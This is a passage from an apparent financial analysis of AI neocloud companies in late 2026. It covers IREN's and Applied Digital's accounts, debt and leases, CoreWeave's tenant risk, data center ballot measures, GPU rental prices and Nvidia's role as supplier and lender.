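The Microsoft figure assumes that the contract covers 200 megawatts. The table gives revenue rather than profit, and IREN has to buy the GPUs, which lose value much faster than a building does. But the table shows why a company with a power connection would rather use it for AI, and why IREN needs so much more money per megawatt than Applied Digital.

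### IREN's latest accounts

IREN published its results for July to September on 5 November. In the table, the total for the earlier quarter is the sum of its two parts.

| $ million | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud revenue | 71 | 200 |
| Bitcoin mining revenue | 67 | 28 |
| Total revenue | 138 | 228 |
| Net loss | 684 | 263 |

IREN reported a gross margin of 86 percent on its AI business, but that figure excludes depreciation and so leaves out the cost of the GPUs.

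IREN had $10.2 billion of debt and $5.8 billion of cash at the end of September, although $2.3 billion of the cash was restricted, mostly for buying GPUs. *What IREN (IREN) Said on Its Q1 Earnings Call* (Bannon, 2026) reports that the company planned to spend about $15 billion more by the end of June 2027. Cash and agreed loans covered $9 billion of that, leaving $6 billion unfunded.

IREN listed possible sources of $12 billion to $15 billion in funding, including customer prepayments and loans against its data centers and GPUs. It owns about $6 billion of data center assets that no lender has a claim on. If it borrowed 70 percent of the value of those assets, it would raise $4.2 billion.

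IREN also cut its spending plan. Daniel Roberts, the co-chief executive, blamed the cost and availability of capital and said customers still wanted more computing. "We are not going to grow at all costs," he said. Roberts had an incentive to blame financing rather than weak demand, but one of IREN's new contracts supports his explanation. The customer agreed to pay $22 million a year per megawatt for five years and to prepay about 90 percent of the cost of the GPUs. So higher financing costs were already slowing construction in November, while at least some customers were still willing to pay higher prices and to pay early.

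### The $20 billion backlog

IREN's backlog was $20.3 billion at the end of September, 22 percent more than in June, according to EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026). Microsoft accounted for $9.6 billion, Nvidia for $3.4 billion, and AI developers and resellers for the other $7.2 billion.

Microsoft and Nvidia both have investment-grade credit ratings, so about two thirds of the backlog comes from customers that are very likely to be able to pay. Their ratings also help IREN borrow. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that two of CoreWeave's loan agreements let it borrow up to 90 cents per dollar against contracts with investment-grade customers, but only 75 cents against contracts with other customers, including the leading AI labs. If IREN's lenders apply similar limits, IREN will have to put more of its own money into the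 remaining third of its backlog.

The Microsoft contract was originally worth $9.7 billion over five years, and nearly all of that revenue is still to come. IREN handed over the first of four data centers in August. Microsoft then asked for changes to the network so that all 200 megawatts could run newer AI models. The changes cost little, but they and the timing of supplier deliveries delayed IREN's main target of $4 billion in annualized revenue. IREN now expects to reach it in January 2027 instead of December, or by the end of February if suppliers are late.

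At the end of September, IREN's annualized revenue was $1 billion. At that rate it would need 20 years to work through its backlog, and at $4 billion it would need five. Each month's delay in adding the other $3 billion postpones up to $250 million of revenue, while IREN keeps paying interest on the equipment. Since the customer asked for the change, IREN will probably collect the money later, but it can't easily wait because it still has $6 billion to raise.

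### Nvidia's two roles

Nvidia sells GPUs to IREN and has agreed to rent computing power from it. IREN expected the $3.4 billion contract to bring in about $0.7 billion a year. Nvidia also has an option to invest up to $2.1 billion in IREN.

The contract is valuable because Nvidia can afford to pay. It is weaker evidence of demand than the Microsoft contract, since Nvidia gains when IREN buys GPUs and might rent capacity partly to encourage those purchases.

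The option is less dependable than the contract. If Nvidia exercised it in full, it would cover about a third of the $6 billion, but Nvidia does not have to use it. Options like this normally fix the share price in advance, and if IREN's shares trade below that price, Nvidia could buy them more cheaply on the market. So the money is least likely to arrive when IREN's shares have fallen and the company most needs cash. Nvidia also became more selective in November about which neoclouds it would support financially, which unsettled investors, according to *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ: APLD) Financing Costs Dwarf Its Rent* (Prior, 2026).

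### Why IREN fell further than its more indebted rivals

IREN's shares fell 17 percent on 5 November, during the sell-off that followed the elections. The company's results did not cause the fall, because they were published after the market closed. The shares then rose more than 6 percent in late trading, but Cantor Fitzgerald cut its price target from $99 to $47, Macquarie from $90 to $55 and HC Wainwright from $74 to $56, according to EconoTimes' *Three Brokerages Lower IREN Price Targets After AI Cloud Revenue Jump* (2026).

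By midday on 24 November the shares had lost half their value in a month and were at $12.46, barely a quarter of Cantor's new target. They fell 15 percent that morning, slightly more than CoreWeave's or Nebius's. Moadel pointed out that the company with the least debt was falling the most, which suggests that debt alone does not explain the collapse.

That morning is weak evidence, though. The differences were only one or two percentage points at midday. Neocloud shares had jumped the day before, and the shares that rise most in a rebound often fall most when it ends. Investors were also worried about the Federal Reserve and sanctions on Iran, and Nvidia was down 8 percent, none of which was specific to IREN.

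The longer period from early September to mid-November is stronger evidence for the same point. IREN again fell the most of the three and CoreWeave the least, even though IREN had the least debt and CoreWeave by far the most.

But the dollar amount of debt is a poor measure of the risk to shareholders. The next table compares each company's debt with the value of its shares at midday on 24 November. The share values are estimates, and IREN's is based on about 400 million shares, the number implied by its loss of 66 cents a share.

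| | Value of shares | Debt, 30 September | Debt per $1 of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| IREN | $5.0 billion | $10.2 billion | $2.10 |
| CoreWeave | about $20 billion | $46.9 billion | $2.30 |
| Nebius | about $25 billion | $14.0 billion (long-term only) | $0.60 |

By this measure IREN was almost as indebted as CoreWeave, partly because its share price had fallen. A month earlier, at about $25 a share, IREN had owed only about $1 for every $1 of shares. It also held more cash relative to its debt than CoreWeave did in June.

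The money IREN still had to raise probably mattered more than what it already owed. The $6 billion gap in its spending plan was larger than the company's market value. To fill it by selling shares at $12.46, IREN would have needed to issue about 480 million, more than it already had outstanding. At the price a month earlier, it would have needed half as many. IREN has other ways to raise the money and can slow construction further, but shareholders had good reason to fear a large share sale.

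Financing therefore still looks like a major cause of IREN's fall, more because of the cost of raising new money than because of existing debt. It can't be the only cause, since a customer and suppliers caused the delay to the $4 billion target, and investors were selling AI shares generally.

### Applied Digital's leases and accounts

By the end of July, Applied Digital had leased out about 1,410 megawatts for roughly $36 billion over 15 years. One hyperscaler, which the company doesn't name, accounts for 810 megawatts and about $20 billion. The hyperscaler's three leases are take-or-pay, so it owes the rent whether or not it uses the buildings.

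CoreWeave accounts for about $11 billion, according to *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Carries $11 Billion In CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Exposure* (Scott, 2026). That is less than a third of the total, but the company is more dependent on CoreWeave today than that share implies. The only AI data centers Applied Digital had running by July, with 175 megawatts of capacity, were at Polaris Forge 1, the North Dakota campus it leases to CoreWeave. The unnamed hyperscaler's first sites are not due to open until 2027.

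Applied Digital's revenue is a poor guide to its rent. Revenue from June to August 2026 was $341.9 million, while analysts had expected $125 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026). Most of it came from the company's AI data centers, where it was fitting out buildings for tenants. Fitting out makes very little profit. In the previous quarter, Applied Digital received $152.4 million for this work and spent $145.6 million on it. Base rent that quarter was only $44.1 million, but the company kept about 90 percent of it after paying the running costs that tenants don't reimburse.

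Investors seem to have understood this. Applied Digital's shares rose just 0.2 percent on 8 October, the day after the results, according to *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Fiscal Q1 2027 Revenue Surges* (Scott, 2026). Most builders did worse that day, including CoreWeave, which fell 7 percent. Around 12 October Applied Digital's shares traded at $23.25, according to InTickers' *Applied Digital Corporation (APLD) Stock Analysis*, which implies a market value of about $6.6 billion. Investors were not yet treating Applied Digital, CoreWeave's landlord, as if it shared all of CoreWeave's problems.

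### Bonds that depend on a tenant

Applied Digital had about $5 billion of debt and $4.2 billion of cash before the October results, according to *Will Applied Digital Fall on Q1 Earnings Tonight After Sinking 6% Intraday?* (Richmond, 2026). It had borrowed most of the money before the buildings were ready, and it spent about $2.07 billion on construction and other long-lived assets from June to August.

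Applied Digital borrows through separate subsidiaries for separate projects. In June one of them sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7 percent, mainly to finance a 150-megawatt building for CoreWeave, the fourth on the Polaris Forge 1 campus. A similar sale the previous November was at 10 percent, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). Another subsidiary had already sold $2.15 billion of bonds at a yield of about 7.2 percent for Polaris Forge 2, a campus for a different customer.

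Interest on those two bonds is about $256 million a year. Rent was at an annual rate of $176 million in the spring, before the second CoreWeave building began to open, so Prior is right that financing costs were larger than rent. That is normal for a developer in the middle of construction, and the unspent cash earns some interest. The shortfall becomes dangerous if the buildings are late or the tenant doesn't pay once they open.

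After subtracting the Polaris Forge 2 bonds and adding the June sale, Applied Digital had at most about $4 billion of debt tied to buildings let to CoreWeave. That is only part of the roughly $14 billion of low-rated bonds said to finance data centers let only to CoreWeave. The other $10 billion would have to come from CoreWeave's other landlords, so the total remains unconfirmed.

### From the lender to CoreWeave's customer

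Bond investors lend to Applied Digital's subsidiary, which constructs the building. A CoreWeave subsidiary leases the building and fills it with GPUs bought with loans from other lenders. A customer pays CoreWeave for computing, and CoreWeave uses that money to pay its rent, electricity bills and loans. Applied Digital's subsidiary covers its running costs from the rent and pays the bond investors with what remains.

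In the spring Applied Digital agreed to a new tenant for its existing CoreWeave leases. It described the tenant as a CoreWeave subsidiary whose refinancing had an investment-grade rating of A3. The refinancing is probably the $8.5 billion loan that CoreWeave arranged in March against a contract with Meta. If so, much of the rent ultimately comes from Meta, a far safer source than CoreWeave's general income.

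Applied Digital got two other protections from CoreWeave, the tenant's parent company. One is a springing guarantee, which takes effect if a specified event occurs. The other is a $50 million letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't. It would cover about two months' rent on the 175 megawatts already running.

The guarantee is worth most if the subsidiary has a problem that the parent doesn't share. If CoreWeave itself failed, Applied Digital would probably rank equally with its other unsecured creditors, whose bonds were trading at about 75 cents on the dollar in late November.

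Investors in the June bond had less protection when they bought it. Applied Digital had only a memorandum of understanding to move the fourth building's lease to a CoreWeave subsidiary, and the move would happen only once that subsidiary had an investment-grade rating.

### If the tenant pays late, pays less or leaves

A rough model of a building like the fourth one shows how much could go wrong before its lenders lost money. If the building is finished and rents for $1.8 million per megawatt a year, it brings in $270 million annually. Running costs take 10 percent of that, and the interest on $1.59 billion at 7 percent is $111 million a year.

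| What the tenant does | Rent received in the year | Left after running costs and interest |
|---|---|---|
| Pays as agreed | $270 million | $132 million |
| Pays three months late | $203 million | $64 million |
| Negotiates a 30 percent cut | $189 million | $51 million |
| Leaves, and the building is empty for a year | nothing | shortfall of $138 million |

Late payment does little lasting harm if the tenant catches up. A rent cut reduces income every year, but rent could fall by almost half and still cover the interest. Applied Digital's shareholders would lose most of their surplus long before the lenders went unpaid.

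This also gives the tenant bargaining power. Applied Digital would be much better off accepting a 30 percent rent cut than leaving the building empty, so it might agree to one if market rents had fallen and CoreWeave threatened to leave.

Repaying the bond is harder than paying the interest. It falls due in 2031, when the lease will have about a decade left, and Applied Digital will probably need a new loan to replace most of it. The income after running costs is 2.2 times the interest. If new lenders wanted the same margin of safety, the most they would lend is:

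new loan = income after running costs / (2.2 × interest rate)

With the full rent and a 7 percent interest rate, that roughly matches the old loan. At 10 percent, the rate on the earlier bonds, lenders would advance only $1.1 billion. If the rent had also been cut by 30 percent, they would advance about $740 million, less than half what the bondholders were owed. Four years of surpluses at the full rent could supply about $530 million, if the subsidiary kept them. Bondholders can therefore lose money even if CoreWeave never misses a month's rent, because the new lenders will consider CoreWeave's credit in 2031.

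If the tenant went bankrupt, it could either keep the lease and make up the missed rent, or reject the lease. US law limits a landlord's claim for future rent on a long lease to the rent for 15 percent of the remaining term, up to a maximum of three years' rent. With 14 years left, Applied Digital could claim about two years' rent, and it might collect only part of that.

The lenders who financed the GPUs would have a strong reason to prevent this. Their collateral earns money only while the GPUs are housed and powered, so they would probably want the rent paid for as long as the customer's contract was profitable. Moving thousands of GPUs would be slow, and the customer might leave in the meantime. Applied Digital is therefore in a stronger position than its legal claim alone would give it, at least while Meta or a similar customer is still paying.

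The recent leases suggest that the building could still earn a good rent if it did become empty. The unnamed hyperscaler agreed to pay about $1.7 million per megawatt a year at two sites, about 9 percent less than the rent implied by CoreWeave's leases. A replacement tenant paying that rent would easily cover the interest.

But those leases were signed when AI companies were competing for space. CoreWeave would be most likely to default when demand for computing was falling, and other landlords would then be looking for tenants too. The space CoreWeave left would also compete with another 1.7 gigawatts that Applied Digital was already trying to lease in July, more than four times the capacity CoreWeave had agreed to take.

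## Doubts about demand, construction and prices

CoreWeave had lost a third of its value by 29 October, while the news was mostly about its bonds. Two later shocks had less to do with debt. Neoclouds fell on 30 October after Microsoft and Alphabet reported their spending, and again on 5 November, with the whole market, after the midterm elections. About a third of CoreWeave's fall in dollars to 6 November came in this later period, split roughly evenly before and after the election results.

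### Spending at Microsoft and Alphabet

Both companies published results on 28 October. Microsoft's capital expenditure from July to September was $45.2 billion, below the $50.67 billion analysts had forecast, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected the company to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter and about $170 billion over the year, according to 第一财经's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). The company had earlier planned $175 billion.

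A 3 percent cut is small, but its importance depends on which year it covers. 第一财经 gives the figure for 2026, in which case it would not cover spending in 2027. If it is for Microsoft's financial year, which ends in June 2027, spending could average no more than about $37 billion a quarter in the first half of 2027, which would be a real slowdown.

Microsoft's spending also shifted toward short-lived assets, mostly processors, which rose from half of the total to about three quarters in a year. A company that fills its data centers with its own GPUs may not need to rent as many from neoclouds.

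Microsoft's customers showed no sign of losing interest. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 48 percent, and the company's backlog of commercial contracts grew 73 percent to $677 billion, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Herrera (2026) emphasized in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Microsoft's spending was still rising.

Alphabet worried investors for the opposite reason. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's capital expenditure was 121 percent of its operating cash flow, and that it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes. To meet its plan for 2026, Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter.

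| | Microsoft | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, July–September | $45.2 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Increase from a year earlier | 30% | 114% |
| Growth in cloud revenue | 48% (Azure) | 103% (Google Cloud) |
| Spending plans | about $170 billion for the year | $200 billion in 2026, $300 billion in 2027 |
| Cash left after capital expenditure | positive | −$9.1 billion |
| First reaction of the shares | up 2.9% in late trading | down 12.64% the next day |

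*Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the fall in Alphabet's shares. Spending was only part of the reason, because Google Search revenue grew 12 percent when analysts had expected 15 percent. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who called it "a 'how do we pay for it' problem not a 'nobody wants it' problem".

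Neoclouds can suffer if Microsoft spends too little with them or if Alphabet spends a lot on its own data centers. Microsoft accounts for nearly half of IREN's backlog and has a $17.4 billion contract with Nebius. Those contracts protect revenue for some years, so the risk is that Microsoft will sign fewer new ones. Alphabet competes with neoclouds for chips, electricity and lenders' money, and its new data centers will compete with theirs for customers.

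On 30 October, Moadel wrote about the biggest buyers of computing starting to pull back. The two reports don't show hyperscalers as a group doing so, since Alphabet's planned spending increase for 2027 is 20 times as large as Microsoft's cut. The worry about who would rent from neoclouds was more reasonable, because a hyperscaler can spend more overall and still rent less.

Debt also seems to have mattered less that day than earlier in October. The software companies Cloudflare and Snowflake fell 12 percent and 9 percent, about as much as CoreWeave and Nebius. On 22 October, when investors were worried about financing, Cloudflare had risen while the neoclouds fell.

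### What voters decided about data centers

On 3 November voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and backed some form of restriction in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial developments. CNBC gave the same totals, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), as did Stanciuc (2026) in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states, perhaps because she includes other kinds of votes.

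| State | Result | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Gina Hinojosa elected governor | She wants an immediate pause in new approvals until the state has protections for electricity and water |
| Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms elected governor | She has called for a pause in construction |
| Georgia | Democrats won control of the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities | Data centers could face different terms for electricity |
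| Maine | Hannah Pingree elected governor | She has called for a pause |
| Ohio | 21 local measures | Several towns banned data centers, some only above 25 megawatts |
| Illinois | 7 local measures, all decided against data centers | Some towns backed pauses or restrictions, while other votes were only advisory |
| Wisconsin | 1 local measure | Any development costing more than $450 million there needs voters' approval |

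The local limits are strict enough to stop a typical AI data center. The 150-megawatt building that Applied Digital is constructing for CoreWeave would exceed both the 25-megawatt limit and the $450 million limit. But each limit applies to only one community, so a developer can look for a site elsewhere.

A statewide pause would be harder to avoid. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Wells Fargo estimate that 27 percent of planned US data center capacity, measured in gigawatts, was in Texas. A Texas pause could delay at most that share, since projects that already have approval would presumably go ahead.

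None of this had changed state law by 5 November. The new governors don't take office until January, and Hinojosa described the pause as a stopgap until the Texas legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, the state's new US senator, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that is projected to cost Texas almost $3.3 billion, but state legislators would have to make that change.

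Some commentators claimed more than the results showed. Thoelcke quotes Eric Weiner, an editor at Bloomberg, as saying that new governors in Texas and Ohio were "there to block it". But Ruddock doesn't mention an Ohio governor among the winners who had called for a pause, and the clearest restrictions in Ohio came from towns.

### The two days after the election

Trading on the morning of 4 November is better evidence of the election's effect on neocloud stocks than the crash the next day. The S&P 500 was up more than 1 percent that morning, but IREN was down 5.9 percent, CoreWeave 5.4 percent, and Galaxy Digital, which owns a large data center campus in West Texas, 4.3 percent. *Texas Blue Wave Could Threaten 27% Of Planned U.S. Data Center Power* (Tiarsmith, 2026) found that the companies with the largest Texas operations had fallen the most. Nebius, whose data center for Microsoft is in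 New Jersey, was down only about 2 percent, according to *IREN Falls 5%, CoreWeave Drops 4%* (Moadel, 2026).

On Thursday 5 November all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell, and the index lost 4.4 percent. The chipmakers Micron and AMD each lost about 17 percent, as much as IREN. Investors already knew the main election results on Wednesday morning, when the market was rising. They may have needed a day to think through the consequences, but the election may have been only part of the reason for Thursday's fall.

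Dan Ives, an analyst and longtime optimist about technology shares, told Mollman that investors were behaving as if the election would end the AI buildout. The Nasdaq recovered only 1.09 percent on Friday, though CoreWeave rose 5.1 percent and AMD about 11 percent. President Trump promised to work with states that wanted data centers, but most of the new restrictions were about local land use, over which a president has little direct power.

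### The rule on Chinese customers

Chinese AI companies have been using Nvidia chips they can't import by renting them in data centers outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

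The backlogs described earlier give a rough limit on how much neocloud business the rule could affect. Microsoft and Nvidia account for about 64 percent of IREN's backlog, so Chinese companies can account for at most about 36 percent. The true share is probably much smaller, because the remainder also includes every other AI developer and reseller that IREN serves. OpenAI and Meta made up about two thirds of CoreWeave's backlog in September 2025. Nebius's largest contracts are also with American companies.

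The indirect effect could be larger. If Chinese companies give up GPUs in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, the owners will look for other customers and may cut their prices. Niles told BNN Bloomberg that the restrictions could weaken demand for AI chips and computing capacity. Most GPU rents rose in the first full week after the rule took effect, but it is too soon to judge the rule's effect because companies may take months to get licenses or wind down contracts.

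### What GPUs rented for

GPU rental prices are the most direct evidence of whether customers wanted less computing. Nvidia's A100 dates from 2020 and its H100 from 2022, while the B200 and B300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation.

| GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Date | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 | mid-October 2026 | index of neocloud transactions |
| H100 | $3.53 | 12–18 October | median advertised rate |
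| B200 | $9.52 | 28 November | implied price |
| B300 | $10.85 | 28 November | implied price |

The H100 prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised rate was 29 percent higher than the transaction price, probably in part because large customers negotiate discounts. The Blackwell prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). They are estimates rather than records of completed rentals, so the table doesn't reliably show how much more a B200 costs to rent than an H100.

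The direction of prices is more useful. In November, rents at providers other than hyperscalers rose 4.4 percent for the A100, 6.7 percent for the H100 and 10.9 percent for the B200, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). EconoTimes does not name the company that collected the data, so these figures deserve less weight than a published index. However, the implied price of the B300 fell 5.7 percent in the last full week of the month.

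The supply of GPUs was growing at the same time. Microsoft alone had added 24 data centers in the previous quarter. If demand for computing had not grown, the extra supply should have pushed rents down.

Neoclouds earn much of their revenue from multi-year contracts, whose prices can vary widely. Under IREN's new five-year contract, the customer pays $22 million per megawatt a year. If each GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a megawatt supports 500 GPUs and the price is about $5 per GPU-hour. On the same assumption, the price in IREN's older Microsoft contract is about $2.30. Some of the difference is because newer chips do more work per megawatt, but the comparison gives no sign that long-term prices were falling.

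The rise in rents therefore contradicts the idea that demand for computing had already weakened in November, when neocloud shares were falling. Investors who doubted demand must have been thinking mostly about later years, when many more data centers will be open and today's contracts will start to expire.

### Cheaper AI output

The price of AI output was falling. AI companies charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. From October to November, paid use rose 79 percent but the average price per token fell 39 percent, so spending on tokens grew only 8 percent, compared with 40 percent in October.

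Growth of 40 percent a month could not have lasted, since it would have multiplied spending by more than 50 in a year. Growth of 8 percent a month would still multiply spending by two and a half.

The average price can also fall when no seller cuts a price. Suppose customers buy 50 million tokens from an expensive model at $4 per million and 50 million from a cheap one at $1, for an average of $2.50. If use of the cheap model triples, the average falls to $1.75 with both prices unchanged. EconoTimes reports higher use of two cheap Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, so something similar probably happened in November. DeepSeek runs part of V4.1 Flash on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), so some of the extra use brings no business to companies that rent out Nvidia GPUs.

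What lower prices mean for GPU rents depends on why they fell. The amount of computing that customers need is:

computing needed = number of tokens × computing per token

The table applies this to November's figures in two extreme cases.

| Reason for the 39% lower price | Computing needed | AI companies' revenue per unit of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Each token needs 39% less computing | up 9% | almost unchanged |
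| Sellers accept less money for the same computing | up 79% | down 40% |

In the efficient case, AI companies can pay the same rent as before, and they need slightly more GPUs because use has grown faster than efficiency. If each token takes 39 percent less computing, use has to grow by at least 64 percent to keep the same number of GPUs busy. If use had grown by only 30 percent, a fifth of the GPUs would have become unnecessary.

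In the price-war case, demand for GPUs soars, but the AI company earns 40 percent less from every hour of GPU time. It can pay the rent out of its profit margin or with investors' money for a while, but eventually it has to raise prices, use less computing or ask for a lower rent.

Niles thought a price war was already under way. He told BNN Bloomberg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed their combined revenue growth and widened their losses, and that cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were adding to the pressure. He expected the models to become interchangeable for many users, which would make it hard for either company to raise prices later. Berman was more hopeful, writing that falling prices typically raise demand, though they might also reduce GPU providers' margins.

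GPU rents in November fit Berman's hopeful reading, since use grew fast enough to push them up. But they don't rule out Niles's concern, because a customer that is losing money can keep bidding up rents until its funding runs out. CoreWeave is particularly exposed to this risk through its OpenAI contracts, so the 4 December report on OpenAI's revenue was more worrying for the company than a fall in token prices would be.

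### How long a GPU has to earn money

A neocloud that buys a GPU also has to guess how long customers will want it. An invented example shows how much depends on the guess. A company borrows $45,000 at 8 percent interest to buy one GPU and its share of the servers and cabling. Customers rent the GPU for 7,000 hours a year, about 80 percent of the time, and it costs $5,000 a year to house and run. All remaining income goes to the lender until the loan is repaid, and the GPU is worth nothing at the end.

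| Rent per hour | Useful for four years | Useful for six years |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | shortfall of $20,700 | shortfall of $5,400 |
| $2.40 | shortfall of $8,000 | surplus of $14,900 |
| $2.80 | surplus of $4,600 | surplus of $33,800 |
| $2.80 at first, falling 15% a year | shortfall of $12,300 | shortfall of $5,000 |

At $2.40 an hour, the same GPU is a good investment if it lasts six years but a bad one if it lasts four. The last row is closer to what usually happens, since older chips have to compete with better ones, so a GPU that looks profitable at today's rent may never earn enough to repay the loan that bought it.

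The lowest constant rent that repays the loan is:

break-even rent = (*C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) + *m*) / *h*

Here *C* is the cost of the GPU, *r* the interest rate, *n* the useful life in years, *m* the yearly running cost and *h* the number of hours rented each year. In the example, the formula gives $2.66 for a four-year life and $2.10 for a six-year life.

Raising the interest rate from 8 to 11 percent adds about 13 cents to either figure, while shortening the useful life from six years to four adds about 55 cents. For a single GPU, doubts about how long it will earn money can therefore matter more than a large increase in borrowing costs. A lender who expects the chip to lose value quickly will also want a higher rate or faster repayment.

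Large companies disagree about how long the equipment lasts. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. These accounting estimates affect reported profit but don't change how long customers will pay to use the machines.

The A100 is a better test. Nvidia introduced it in 2020, and in November 2026 customers were still renting it and paying 4.4 percent more than the month before. That supports the six-year assumption, at least in a period of shortage. Whether an A100 has been a good investment, though, depends on all the rent it has earned since its owner bought it. Higher memory prices may also be helping older chips for now by making new servers more expensive.

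Scarce electricity can lengthen a chip's useful life, because it slows the arrival of new GPUs and so supports the rent on old ones. But it can also shorten that life, because an old GPU uses power that could run a newer one. IREN's newest contract pays more than twice as much per megawatt as its Microsoft contract, so a neocloud with a fixed power supply may want to replace chips that still work and that customers would rent.

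### If construction slows

Niles argues that limits on data centers could weaken demand for AI chips and computing capacity. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, expects that slower construction would instead make capacity scarcer and keep GPU prices high.

Both could be right, because they are partly talking about different markets. A company with no building to put GPUs in has no reason to buy them, so Nvidia's sales would suffer. The customers who would have used that building still want computing, so they will bid for capacity that is already running. Berman also thought some limits on growth would help by bringing supply and demand closer together.

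Whether higher rents can offset construction delays for a neocloud depends on how much capacity it has running, how much it still plans to build and how soon it can raise rents. At CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue per gigawatt, delaying half a gigawatt by a year would postpone about $4.3 billion of revenue. To make that up within the year, CoreWeave would have to raise rents by 29 percent on the 1.7 gigawatts it was already running, but multi-year contracts fix the price of most of that capacity.

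Higher rents would help more when those contracts expire, if the shortage lasts that long. Until then, higher rents would mainly benefit companies with powered sites and GPUs available for short-term rental. Nebius had kept back some of its 2027 capacity for such rentals, but it was behind schedule on the buildings it needed.

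## Berman's forecast and the wider AI market

Larry Berman is a Canadian fund manager with a regular program, *Berman's Call*, on the business channel BNN Bloomberg. In his column of 30 November, he wrote that the correction across the AI sector was unlikely to end while investors still had doubts about neoclouds.

Berman was mainly concerned about credit. He wrote that the circular financing of data centers carried "clear credit contagion risk", the danger that trouble at one borrower spreads to others, and he pointed to the fall in CoreWeave's bonds. He also thought neocloud shares had started from extreme valuations. The late-November rally in AI shares looked to him like an oversold bounce, a rebound that happens mainly because prices have fallen so fast. He thought the sector might not pass its June high for many years.

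Berman named several possible triggers for another fall, including a Federal Reserve rate increase, Jensen Huang's appearance before Congress that week and the political backlash against data centers. The hyperscalers, Nvidia and the neoclouds were not due to publish results again until late January and February, so companies would offer little reassurance before then. Investors already expected a rate increase on 9 December, so the Fed's comments about 2027 could move prices more than the increase itself.

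Berman was still optimistic about the long run. He expected AI to raise productivity significantly and described the weakness as an opportunity for investors. His long-term view had barely changed since the summer, but his short-term advice had become much more cautious. On 27 July, in *Assessing the AI bull and bear case*, Berman (2026) had told readers to "buy the pullbacks" and written that AI was nowhere near as inflated as internet shares in the late 1990s, although he did see some "irrational exuberance".

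The forecast is hard to test because Berman gave no yield, share price or date at which the neoclouds' troubles would count as over. Berman also left open whether neoclouds are dragging other AI companies down or only reacting first to a problem that all AI companies share. Rescuing CoreWeave should lift the whole sector if neoclouds are the cause, but it would not fix a shared problem.

### Nvidia as supplier and lender

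Nvidia is the most obvious link between neoclouds and the rest of the industry. It sells them chips, buys their shares, guarantees some of their data center leases and promises to rent capacity they can't sell. Critics of this circular financing worry that Nvidia is partly paying for its own sales, which would make demand look stronger than it is.

Nvidia's offer to rent back a neocloud's unused GPUs can be worth a lot to the neocloud even if Nvidia never has to rent them. Nvidia began making the offer in July at a fixed rate, so a bank knows the minimum the GPUs will earn. In *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'* (Gioino, 2026), Joe Kaiser, who invests in AI infrastructure, says this written promise lowers the lender's risk and therefore the interest rate.

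High profit margins help Nvidia afford this. Suppose a supplier sells a neocloud $600 million of equipment and finances 70 percent of the price, and the neocloud then fails and repays nothing. The supplier's profit on the deal is:

profit = price × (gross margin − share of the price financed and lost)

Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8 percent, so it would still make about $29 million, while a supplier with a 40 percent margin would lose $180 million. The formula leaves out overheads and, more importantly, the orders the failed customer would have placed later. A lease guarantee can also cost more than the chips in the building earned, because it covers years of rent.

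The next table compares Nvidia's commitments with the $65.3 billion in net income it reported for the three months to 25 October. The figures for shares and credit support come from Nolan's *The AI industry's favorite lender is back in business* (2026), and the figure for purchases from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

| Nvidia's commitment | Amount | Quarters of net income |
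|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies, end of July | nearly $100 billion | 1.5 |
| Credit support for AI companies | $170 billion | 2.6 |
| Promised purchases from suppliers, October | $390 billion | 6.0 |

These are the full amounts at stake, and the likely losses are much smaller. Neoclouds account for only part of these amounts, and about half the money in shares is in companies that make AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia held about $329 million of Nebius shares at the end of June and paid $2 billion for CoreWeave shares in January. Losing both investments would cost it little more than three days' profit.

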